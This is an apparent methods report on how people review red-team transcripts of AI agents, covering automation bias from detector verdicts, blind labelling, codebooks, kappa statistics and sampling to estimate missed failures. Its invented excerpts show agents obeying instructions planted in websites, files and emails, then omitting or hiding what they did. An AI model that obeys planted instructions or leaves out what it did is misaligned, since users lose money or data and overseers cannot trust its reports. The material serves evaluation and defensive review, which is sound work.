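Yet students recorded the detector's category on 264 of the flagged attacks, so a matching category cannot mean that the student agreed there had been a failure. Some students may have entered the kind of failure they were trying to cause, and others may have left the detector's choice in place. The severity ratings have the same problem. At least 82 of the 133 attacks rated high or critical with help were unsuccessful, as were at least 24 of the 35 rated that way without help. Students may have been rating how dangerous the request was, regardless of the assistant's reply.

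### Why agreement does not prove bias

Students received all three kinds of help together, so the study cannot isolate the detector's effect. The suggested attacks may have drawn worse replies from the assistant, which could explain the rise in severe ratings. Severe ratings became about three times as common and successes nearly four times as common, which is roughly what stronger attacks would produce.

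The attacks that students wrote themselves give a slightly better comparison. These succeeded 12.9% of the time in the sessions with help (17 of 132) and 4.4% in the sessions without it. Park and colleagues suggest that students had learned tactics from the program's examples. But the data also fit another explanation, that the detector and the drafts led students to count weaker replies as failures.

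High agreement is weak evidence of bias because a careful reader will also agree with a detector when it is right. Many categories were also easy to guess. If a student asks how to run a propane heater in a sealed garage and the assistant helps, both the student and the detector will probably choose "safety". Agreeing also took no effort because students were editing drafts that already had a category and severity.

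To measure the detector's influence, researchers would need to know what people choose on the same transcripts without seeing a verdict. If they picked the detector's category 70% of the time, seeing the verdict could account for much of the rise to 96%, but if they already picked it 95% of the time, the verdict would have made almost no difference. Park and colleagues recommend having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help, which would also show how many attacks actually succeeded.

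### Experiments on the effect of advice

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides better evidence that suggestions change people's labels. In a controlled experiment, 410 people labeled material for which several answers were reasonable, with or without suggestions from a language model. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the overall distribution of labels. They were also more confident, but no faster.

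Language models scored higher when Schroeder and colleagues used those labels to grade them. This supports Dubois and colleagues' advice to hide a scanner's answers from the people whose labels will be used to test it.

A model's suggestions can raise people's accuracy without helping them catch the model's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and 5.3 points, which could be chance, on questions it had got wrong. People tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

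Xu and colleagues also found that, in tests where an AI agent might be secretly sabotaging its task, people recognised warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. A reviewer who just copies the model's verdict doesn't apply their own knowledge of those warning signs.

### Two studies in which help improved review

A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes to check each debt collection case for more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI assistant for these checks and tested it with 66 law students (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

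After 80 minutes of training, the students were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, giving 204 reviews in each group. The assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not satisfied, explained why, and linked to quotes in the case files, which averaged 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues scored the answers against the majority view of three trained annotators who worked independently.

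Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement (about 94% correct, against 88%) and spent 25.9% less time on it (about 37 seconds, against 49). The largest gains were on facts that took long to find. For example, accuracy on the date of the debtor's last payment rose from 78% to 88%. Students rejected fewer valid cases over this date and caught slightly more of the real defects (97%, against 91%).

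The trial provides much less evidence on rare, serious problems. Only 11 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. Students without the assistant caught eight and students with it caught nine. Some automation bias also remained. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some on points that the other group had judged correctly.

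The other study concerns an AI system that carries out scientific research and saves a detailed record of each step. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted 36 errors in a paper about one of the system's projects, excluding errors that would have been very easy or almost impossible to spot. Eight machine-learning researchers then each had an hour to find problems. Four worked from the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved records and an "audit agent", an AI system that answered questions about those records.

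| Measure | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The group with the audit agent also had more information, and the other group was not allowed to use AI tools, so the study does not show how much the audit agent contributed by itself. Queen and colleagues describe one reviewer who corrected the agent. The agent had reported a numerical error, and it withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that explained the number.

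Even with this help, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the planted errors. In a separate test, AI auditors scored an F1 of 0.965 when they had a list of 50 claims, half of them altered, to check against the records, but 0.268 with only the report. Finding errors in a whole paper is harder because someone has to decide what to check, and the audit agent can't help a reviewer who never asks about the right claim.

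### What may explain the different results

| | Shopping assistant | Court cases | Research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Whether a reply was, for example, unsafe or manipulative | Whether documents met seven requirements | Whether a paper had errors |
| What they could check | The conversation | Quotes linked to the case files | The code, and for one group the full records |
| Reviewers | Students, mostly new to red-teaming | Law students trained for the task | Machine-learning researchers |
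| Standard for a right answer | The students' own conclusions | Independent labels | Planted errors |

The court and research studies had an outside standard, so they could show whether people became more accurate. Park and colleagues had no such standard, so their study could not show whether help made the students better judges, made them worse or made no difference.

The type of question probably matters too. A reader can check a payment date against a quote in seconds, but can't tell from a single quote whether a sales pitch is manipulative. In a red-team corpus, a claim like "the agent emailed a file to an address the user never mentioned" is closer to the payment date in how easily a reader can check it. Teams could reasonably show verdicts for these failures first, and be more cautious with failures that depend on judgement.

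The machine's accuracy may explain even more. The court assistant alone was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and always did better than students working without it, so people who just copied such a tool would still become more accurate. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they were not just copying, although those differences could be chance. Reviewers who copied the invented scanner would be wrong on about 85% of its flags.

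Expertise may have helped as well, but none of the three studies compared experts with novices.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The most direct remedy is to hide the machine's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that people rely less on an AI's mistakes if they have to decide before seeing its advice.

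The software should save the reader's first answer even if they later change it. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in chatbots, annotators first labelled conversations alone. They then reviewed the cases where a model judge disagreed with them, with its label and reasons in view. In many of these cases, they found the judge's label acceptable. Its reasons may have shown them something they had missed, or may just have been persuasive. The researchers therefore warn against treating the second round as independent agreement.

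Hiding the verdict adds little reading time, since someone has to read the transcript anyway, but the team loses any time the verdict might have saved. Hiding it also fails if the queue contains only flagged transcripts, because readers then know what the scanner decided. Adding one unflagged transcript for every three flagged ones would hide the verdict better. For the 1,170 flags in the invented corpus, that adds 390 transcripts and 39 hours of reading.

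A blind check on a sample takes less work. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 chatbot replies to users who disagreed with the chatbot. A second expert labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the model judge's. On the hardest distinction, the judge agreed with the first expert (a kappa of 0.52) almost as well as the two experts agreed with each other (0.54). The similar scores suggest that the judge's score was low because the categories were hard to apply. In the invented corpus, having two people read the same 100 transcripts would take 20 hours.

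### Hiding confidence scores and showing evidence

Jain and colleagues asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI fact-checker. To test which parts of an AI's advice cause problems, they showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

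| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

Showing people quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but misled people when it was wrong.

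Hiding the confidence score made less difference. People who saw only a verdict and a score relied too much on wrong verdicts. Those who saw only the verdict also did worse when it was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. When the display included evidence and reasoning, people were misled with or without the score. Hiding the score therefore helps little if the verdict and the argument for it stay on the screen, but it has almost no downside. Software can still use the score to order the queue, and reviewers may not lose useful information. In Xu and colleagues' tests of detecting deception, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

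In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and quoted evidence no longer helped them. The full display, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without help. A team that tests its display on new reviewers should test it again after a few months.

A tool that requires evidence must also check that the evidence is real. The court assistant picked out quotes, software searched the case files for each one, and the assistant could use only those the software found. A transcript tool could easily do the same, although a real quote can still support a wrong conclusion.

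Quotes are also poor at showing what is missing. For the email attack in which an assistant hid an urgent message, a scanner could quote the message and the tool call that marked it as read, but the reader would still have to read the whole summary to confirm that it left the message out. If the scanner misses the attack entirely, the reader will have no quote to check.

### Keeping disagreements visible

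If a reader's decision overwrites the scanner's, the team loses a record of where the scanner goes wrong. Park and colleagues' dashboard keeps both decisions when they differ. Four practitioners tried it in interviews, but the researchers did not test whether it led to better decisions.

Careful readers of the invented corpus would reject about 990 of the scanner's flags, and a second person would need 99 hours to reread those transcripts and resolve every disagreement. The team could instead recheck a random 100, which would take ten hours, and any others that would be especially serious if the scanner were right.

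Showing readers two opposing arguments may not help them decide. Jain and colleagues showed one group two arguments about each sentence, one for calling it accurate and one for calling it inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but people did no better than without help, even when the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored both arguments.

Teams may also want a second model to settle disagreements. It should not see the first model's verdict, because models can be swayed too. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim about an earlier screening can change a model judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

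### Planting failures with wrong verdicts

A team can measure how many failures readers miss by mixing known failures into the queue, as Queen and colleagues did with planted errors. To measure automation bias, the team would also have to plant wrong verdicts. It could give 20 transcripts with known failures to ten readers, showing five of them the verdict "no failure" and the other five no verdict. If the first group missed 30 of its 100 chances to find a failure and the second missed 15, the wrong verdict would have roughly doubled the number of misses. The team could then use clean transcripts with false flags to measure how often a flag leads readers to report failures that aren't there.

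Each set would take the ten readers 20 hours in total. Testing a single reader would take less time but be much less informative, because someone who missed six of 20 failures could have a true miss rate from about 12% to 54%.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains some deliberately wrong verdicts, or they may feel tricked when they find out. The warning will probably make them more careful than usual, so the test may underestimate how often they follow a wrong verdict in ordinary work.

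## Labelling failures: what qualitative analysis software offers

Two reviewers can agree that a transcript contains a failure and still describe it differently. If one writes "prompt injection" and the other writes "misleading summary", nobody can reliably count either kind of failure. Social scientists have the same problem with interviews, and since the 1980s they have developed software for attaching shared labels to text.

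### How researchers code interviews

A code is a label for a kind of behaviour or idea, and coding means attaching codes to passages. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, used this method on interviews with 28 people who attack language models. They followed grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from their material instead of starting with a list. The work had three stages:

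1. In open coding, they tagged anything of interest. This produced 265 overlapping tags on more than 2,000 highlighted passages.
2. In axial coding, they grouped the tags into 16 categories, with some left over, and looked for links between them, such as how a person's motives led to a choice of strategy.
3. In selective coding, they went back over the categories, tags and interviews to settle a final account, which includes 12 strategies and 35 techniques of attack.

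Two researchers coded the first three interviews together, and one of the interviewees then joined them as a third analyst. The three divided the next ten among themselves, then coded two more together and defined many of the tags. The first author coded the remaining 13 alone, so nearly half the interviews depended on one person's reading.

Grounded theory also relies on constant comparison. Each time researchers add a passage to a code, they compare it with the passages already there to see whether all of them show the same thing. If not, they change the code's definition or split the code.

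NVivo, ATLAS.ti and MAXQDA are the best-known programs for this work.

| What the program supports | How a red-team reviewer could use it |
|---|---|
| Codes attached to exact passages | Mark the tool call that did the harm, not just the transcript |
| Memos (dated notes on a code, passage or document) | Record why a case was hard to decide |
| Retrieval of every passage under a code | Compare 30 examples of one failure side by side |
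| Merging and splitting codes | Join two names for the same failure, or separate attempts from successes |
| A record of changes, such as NVivo's event log | Find out when a code changed and who changed it |

### From three excerpts to a codebook entry

In these three invented excerpts, an attacker has planted an instruction in material that an agent reads.

| Excerpt | A reviewer's first notes |
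|---|---|
| A. A user asks a travel assistant for the cheapest refundable room. Hidden text on a hotel's website tells assistants to choose the premier rate. The assistant books it and reports, "Your refundable room is booked." | Obeyed the website. The report is true but leaves out the price. |
| B. A user asks a file assistant to tidy a folder. A note in the folder tells assistants to email the contracts to an outside address. The assistant tries, but the mail tool crashes. It reports, "The folder is tidy." | Obeyed the note. Only the crash prevented a leak. No mention of the attempt. |
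| C. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox. One email tells assistants to skip messages from the bank. The summary skips a fraud warning and ends, "I left out some messages." | Obeyed the email. Admits a gap but not what is in it. |

The reviewer gives all three the code "obeys planted instruction" and adds a second code, "hides what it did". After comparing the passages, the reviewer writes a memo: "All three users are left unaware, but I can't tell whether any agent meant to conceal anything." The reviewer then renames the second code "unreported action", which describes only what the record shows.

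After comparing A with B, the reviewer decides that a blocked attempt counts, for the same reason that failed attempts count when reviewers close flags. A colleague has been using "misleading summary" for similar passages, so the two of them merge the codes and note the old name. They keep "obeys planted instruction" separate because an agent can obey an attacker and openly report it, or do something unasked with no attacker involved.

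| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Code | Unreported action |
| Definition | The agent does or attempts something the user did not ask for, or skips something the user did ask for, and its final message does not tell the user enough to notice. |
| Include | Attempts that a tool error stopped |
| Exclude | Routine steps that the task requires, such as opening a file |
| Passages to mark | The action or omission, the final message and any planted instruction |
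| Clear example | Excerpt B |
| Borderline case | Excerpt C. Include it, because the user cannot tell that a fraud warning is missing. Exclude a similar case if the assistant names the message it skipped. |

The codebook is the list of all such entries. The borderline case may be the most useful part of an entry, because the next reviewer with a similar transcript can follow the earlier decision.

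### Why criteria change as people read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they work them out partly by grading. In the study, nine practitioners used a prototype called EvalGen to build automatic checks for an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was picking out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

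Participants added grading criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any answer containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept answers in which most entities were proper nouns. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer that did not seem bad, to stay consistent.

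Each participant had at most 40 minutes, usually on a task the researchers had chosen, so unfamiliarity may have caused some of the drift. Red-team reviewers face much the same unfamiliarity when they open a new corpus.

Later work has mostly been about managing the changes. *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) describes a program in which people attach notes to a model's outputs as they read. The program keeps the notes when people rerun the analysis and uses them to suggest a better prompt. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method that sends experts the cases on which several models disagree, then records their decisions in a codebook that people can inspect and reuse. With this method, experts may never see a case that all the models get wrong in the same way.

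When a definition changes, labels applied under the old one become out of date. Suppose the analysts of the invented corpus are labelling 420 transcripts, three from each attack family. After 150, they decide to count blocked attempts as unreported actions. They had applied the "unreported action" label to 15 of the first 150 transcripts (10%), and they apply it to 54 of the remaining 270 (20%). If the first 150 came from an older model and the rest from a newer one, the newer model would appear twice as likely to fail, although the new definition might explain the whole difference.

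How much the analysts must reread depends on whether they widened or narrowed the definition. They widened it, so any missing cases are among the 135 transcripts they left unmarked, which would take 13.5 hours to reread. If they had narrowed it, they would only have to recheck the 15 they had marked. If they had given blocked attempts a separate code from the start, they could now retrieve them in minutes. Starting with narrow codes and merging them later is therefore safer, because a program can merge two codes instantly, but someone has to reread the passages to split one.

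### Readers who disagree with themselves

People also label the same item differently even when the definition hasn't changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the increase could be due to chance.

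Individual ratings were much less stable. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated ratings match exactly, was 0.59. A person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently say the person had changed their mind. Transcript reviewers may be more consistent, at least on factual codes, because it is easier to judge whether an agent sent an email than to judge the quality of an early idea.

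A team can measure how consistently each reviewer labels by hiding repeated transcripts in the queue. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, gave each of two annotators 80 items a second time. One kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67. For one group of texts, the second annotator's share of "annoying" labels also rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, jumping between days rather than rising gradually. Repeating 20 transcripts would take each red-team reviewer two hours. If reviewers often change their own labels, a team can't expect them to agree closely with each other.

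### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Say two reviewers independently read the same 200 transcripts and mark those that contain an unreported action.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A does not | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But most transcripts contain no failure, so two people marking at random would also agree often. Each reviewer marks 10%. By chance, both would mark 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the transcripts, and both would leave 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% unmarked, giving 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa shows how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

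κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The lower figure describes their work better, because they agreed on only ten of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them marked. With a sample this size, the plausible range for kappa is also wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.7.

Kappa depends on how common the failure is. If both had marked the same 90 transcripts, each had marked ten that the other had not, and neither had marked another 90, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Teams should therefore publish the four counts as well as kappa.

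Rare failures make kappa unstable. At the invented corpus's base rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 transcripts contains about two failures. If analyst A finds both and analyst B finds one, kappa is 0.66, and if B finds neither, it is 0. The analysts would learn more from 200 flagged transcripts, about 30 of which would contain a failure, as long as they report that the result applies only to flagged transcripts.

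The older programs can calculate agreement, but their defaults may not suit transcripts. NVivo compares how many characters two reviewers coded, so two who mark the same failure but highlight passages of different lengths are counted as partly disagreeing. MAXQDA can also simply check whether both reviewers used a code anywhere in a document. For more than two reviewers, ATLAS.ti offers Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can handle missing labels and, in some versions, ordered scales.

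### How researchers built the MAST taxonomy

The 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is a codebook of failures in systems where several AI agents work together. Six expert annotators applied grounded theory to 200 records from seven open-source systems. The records averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators identified 14 kinds of failure in three categories: flaws in a system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result.

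Three of the annotators independently labelled 15 records and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high for such long records and shows that people who know the definitions well can apply them consistently. But the team had refined the definitions through rounds of labelling and discussion, so newcomers with only the written codebook might agree less. A sample of 15 also contains few examples of the rarer failures, so good overall agreement could hide confusion about some of them.

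*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports much lower agreement on a related task. Four experts judged whether cooperating agents had properly established the facts they relied on, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.398. This figure can't be compared precisely with the 0.88 because the two studies used different tasks and statistics. Agreement was probably lower partly because the experts had to recognise when a check was missing, which is harder than spotting something an agent did.

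MAST counts a failure only when a system does not achieve its task. A red team that adopted this definition would not count a leaked file as a failure if the agent also finished its task. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a similar limit, because its taxonomy comes from runs with wrong answers. It does allow several labels per run, since causes can interact. Red-team codebooks also need to allow several labels. In excerpt B, for example, the agent both obeyed a planted instruction and failed to report what it had tried to do.

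### When disagreement is more than a mistake

Some disagreements between a tool and a human coder are simple errors, and the human may have made them. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) compared an AI coding tool called Muse with human coders. On Reddit posts, 66% of the tool's apparent false positives and 74% of its apparent misses came from human codes that did not follow the written definition. On a second dataset, about sustainability, the figure for false positives was 96%. The tool's makers may have been generous to it, but a team should still check the human labels before blaming a scanner for a poor validation score.

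In other cases, the codebook is at fault. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends changing it only when people reread the documents and find a recurring problem that better wording would fix. In a dataset on political violence, the boundary between assassinations and a catch-all "other" category was unclear, and a new rule could fix it. Labels for government attacks on civilians were also unreliable, but similar events already had different labels, and rewriting the definition to match them would have built the inconsistency into the codebook. The researchers therefore documented the problem and left the wording alone. They made their repairs one at a time to see the effect of each.

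Some disagreement remains even when raters read carefully and the rules are clear. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each red-team dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explain their ratings. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50, similar to that in the 2022 crowd study.

For attacks aimed at a particular race or gender, raters who were members of the target group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. A majority vote among mostly outside raters would have hidden some of the harm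 that members recognised.

Raters in that study disagreed not only about values but also about whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story broke the rule, and whether to excuse a model that an attacker had tricked. A sentence in the codebook could settle either question, but the people responsible for the policy would have to decide what it says.

| Cause of the disagreement | Example | What to do |
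|---|---|---|
| A reader missed something | One reviewer did not open the tool output | Correct the label |
| The definition is unclear | The rule does not mention fiction | Change the rule and recheck earlier cases |
| Readers weigh the harm differently | A "positive" stereotype offends only some readers | Keep both labels and report the split |
| A reader is inconsistent | The same transcript gets a new label a month later | Add borderline examples or a second reader |

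When two ratings were at least two steps apart, Weidinger and colleagues asked a third person to read the dialogue and both explanations, then give a separate rating with reasons. They kept all three ratings. These arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of choosing a side. The method gives a team a basis for deciding without deleting dissenting ratings, but the arbitrator isn't an independent reader because they have seen the earlier ratings.

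### Help from language models

*Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLooM, which drafts codes from a collection of texts. It clusters summaries of the texts, as Clio does, but its language model also writes a rule for what belongs in each cluster and then applies the rules to every text. Older topic software might return the words "feminist, feminism", while LLooM returns "Criticism of Feminism" with a rule for recognising it. An analyst can edit these rules.

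*AutoLibra* (2025) starts with people's comments on agent runs, such as "It should have asked before paying." The system breaks these comments into specific points, links them to the agent's behaviour and groups them into measures that a model can apply to new runs. It then checks how much of a fresh set of human comments the measures cover. This is a sensible test of whether the measures are complete, but it can't reveal a failure that no reviewer commented on.

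Several 2025 studies compare codes written by models with codes written by people. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, evaluators who did not know which was which preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices and described them as concise and specific. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* found that models did better on easy sentences and people did better on complex ones, although the human coders tended to over-interpret. Both studies measured the quality of codes for passages already selected. A red team also needs to know whether people who use a model's codes notice fewer kinds of failure.

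### Whether suggested codes narrow what people find

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. Four policy experts looked for topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked alone and then combined their lists, while the other two did the same after seeing 22 topics from GPT-4.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Topics each expert listed | 14 and 21 | 14 and 12 |
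| Topics on both experts' lists | 8 | 6 |
| Topics in the pair's combined list | 27 | 12 |

The experts who saw the model's suggested topics mostly grouped or removed them instead of adding new ones. However, comparing the unaided pair's 27 topics with the aided pair's 12 exaggerates the narrowing. The unaided pair kept every topic they had found (14 plus 21, minus 8 shared), while the aided pair condensed 20 different topics to 12. With only two people in each group, personal habits could also explain much of the gap.

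All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, and the model had missed five of them completely. Most of these were uncommon, but one, civil society advocacy, covered 16.4% of the first set of documents. The model's topics also tended to be broad and overlapping. In a red-team corpus, a suggested topic such as "unsafe behaviour" could combine several failures that need different fixes.

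The experts applied the final list to new interviews at 225 words a minute with the model's labels and 96 without. The model's precision was 71% when measured against the labels the experts chose with its help, but 44% against those they chose without it. Its suggestions had evidently influenced the experts' choices, an example of anchoring.

Schroeder and colleagues, in contrast, found no gain in speed. They tried listing GPT-4's suggested labels, disclosing that the labels came from AI, and highlighting them in advance. People took 66 to 79 seconds per item with the suggestions, compared with 54 without. Part of that increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The items were also short quotes, while Choi and colleagues' experts had to apply 20 topics to long interviews, where suggestions can save more searching.

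Participants in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) also objected that researchers who skip manual coding never become familiar with their material, and warned that models can produce a huge number of codes for people to check. *DeTAILS* (2025) describes an earlier tool, CollabCoder, in which analysts code independently with optional suggestions, then discuss and merge their codes.

As with verdicts, red-team reviewers should record their own codes for a first batch before they see a model's suggestions. A team could also test for narrowing by having two reviewers code 50 transcripts with suggestions and two others code the same 50 without them, which would take 20 hours of reviewing in all. The team would then compare the real failures each pair found rather than the number of codes, since a longer list may only contain more names for the same failures.

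### Annotation in transcript tools and in the older programs

Tools built for AI transcripts handle agent records better than software built for analyzing interviews, but they offer less support for a codebook that is still changing.

| Task | NVivo, ATLAS.ti and MAXQDA | Docent |
|---|---|---|
| Attaching a label | To an exact passage | To a whole agent run, with an explanation that can cite passages |
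| Defining labels | Analysts create and change codes as they read | Analysts define a set of allowed labels before adding any |
| Collecting examples | Every passage under a code on one screen | A query that returns a table with links to the transcripts |
| Checking consistency | Between human coders | Between human labels and a model judge |
| Typical material | Interviews and other documents | Large collections of agent runs, with tool calls and stored details |

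According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, Docent's labels are for measuring a judge's performance and keeping track of interesting runs. A label on a whole run is enough for both purposes. But if a reviewer labels a 13-million-token run "unreported action" without citing the passage, the next reader has to search for the action again. Teams should require this citation. They can also start a new label set whenever a definition changes and keep the old one as a record.

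Memos matter as much as labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend noting surprising patterns and where they occurred, because these notes can later lead to a scanner or a correction to the test. A shared spreadsheet is enough for this if each note includes the transcript and message numbers.

A team could also use both kinds of software. For the invented corpus, it could select the 420 transcripts in a transcript tool, export them, and develop the codebook in one of the older programs, where retrieving, merging and splitting are easy. It would then store the final labels with the original records. This adds work and another place where sensitive text is stored, so it suits the first study of a new kind of failure better than routine review.

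Language models can help with constant comparison too, but Transluce warns that a model asked how two transcripts differ will probably report a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It advises using such comparisons to suggest hypotheses, then having a model assess each transcript separately before a person looks at the results.

### Does coding break up the context?

Qualitative researchers have long worried that coding software encourages people to cut text into fragments. An analyst who sees 40 passages on one screen under the same heading may compare them and forget the conversations they came from. The danger is greater with agents. In the email attack, the coded passage might read only "marked message as read", which would look as ordinary in coding software as it would in Hodoscope.

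Defenders of the software reply that each passage stays linked to its place in the document, so analysts can easily check the context. This is an advantage over paper cuttings or a spreadsheet of quotes, but only if the analyst follows the link. ATLAS.ti also lets analysts connect passages to each other and name the relationship. For example, a reviewer could link a planted instruction to the tool call it caused, and that call to the summary that omitted it.

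The codebook can also reduce the problem. Under the entry for "unreported action", reviewers mark the action, the final message and any planted instruction, so retrieval returns all the parts needed to understand the failure. For serious cases, a reviewer can also write a short memo describing the whole run.

Counting codes can also mislead, because a code applied to only one passage may describe the most serious failure in the corpus. Inie and colleagues mostly avoided reporting how many people had mentioned something, reasoning that a technique used by one person is still a technique people can use. A red team does need counts, however, to tell whether a fix has worked.

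## Deciding when to stop and reporting what was found

After the analysts of the invented corpus have read all 1,170 flagged transcripts in their queue, some failures remain undetected. Of the 18,830 transcripts the scanner did not flag, 20 contain the failure it was meant to detect. The analysts may also have overlooked failures in the transcripts they read, and failures that no scanner covers may never have entered the queue.

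Lawyers and medical researchers also have to decide when to stop reading, although software can rank the documents for them. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Researchers writing a systematic review, which summarises the research on a question, screen thousands of papers to find the few that qualify.

### Continuous active learning

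In continuous active learning, the ranking changes as people read. Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe the steps:

1. A keyword search finds a first batch, and reviewers mark each document as relevant or not.
2. A classifier learns from these decisions and scores every document in the collection.
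3. Reviewers read the highest-scoring documents that nobody has read yet.
4. The classifier learns from the new decisions, and the cycle repeats until reviewers have found enough.

In simulations of eight legal tasks, with collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, this method required less reading to reach a given recall than training the classifier on randomly chosen documents. Reviewers found relevant documents quickly until recall reached about 70%, then progress slowed and later almost stopped.

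Red-team analysts could start from a few confirmed failures and use a classifier to reorder the remaining transcripts each time they judge one. But the classifier may favour transcripts that resemble the failures already found. When analysts stop finding failures, there may be few left, or the rest may look different from those already found.

*Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reports simulations in which continuous active learning reached high recall for each facet of a topic as well as for the topic overall. But different failures may have less in common than facets of one legal topic. Transcripts of an assistant hiding an email and a chatbot inventing a dosage share almost no vocabulary, so a separate ranking for each type of failure would be safer.

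### Checking a sample of what nobody read

Legal teams often check their work with an elusion test. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. A team estimates it by reading a random sample of the unreviewed documents.

Suppose the analysts read 300 of the 18,830 unflagged transcripts and find no failure. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts contained one, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

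(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Dividing 3 by the sample size is called the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

One percent of 18,830 is 188, so the scanner may have missed up to 188 failures. If readers confirmed 180 failures among the flagged transcripts, recall could be as low as 180 / (180 + 188), or 49%. The true figure is 90%, but the analysts cannot know that. The base rate of failures in the whole corpus is also 1%, so this sample is only weak evidence that the unflagged transcripts are any cleaner than the corpus was before the scan.

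Larger clean samples give tighter bounds:

| Clean sample | Hours to read | Upper bound on elusion | Missed failures it allows | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample if 20 failures remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 1% | 188 | 49% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.3% | 56 | 76% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 18 | 91% | 3% |

As the last column shows, a large sample will probably contain at least one failure. Finding a failure raises the bound. With one failure in a sample of 300, the bound would be about 1.6%, or nearly 300 transcripts.

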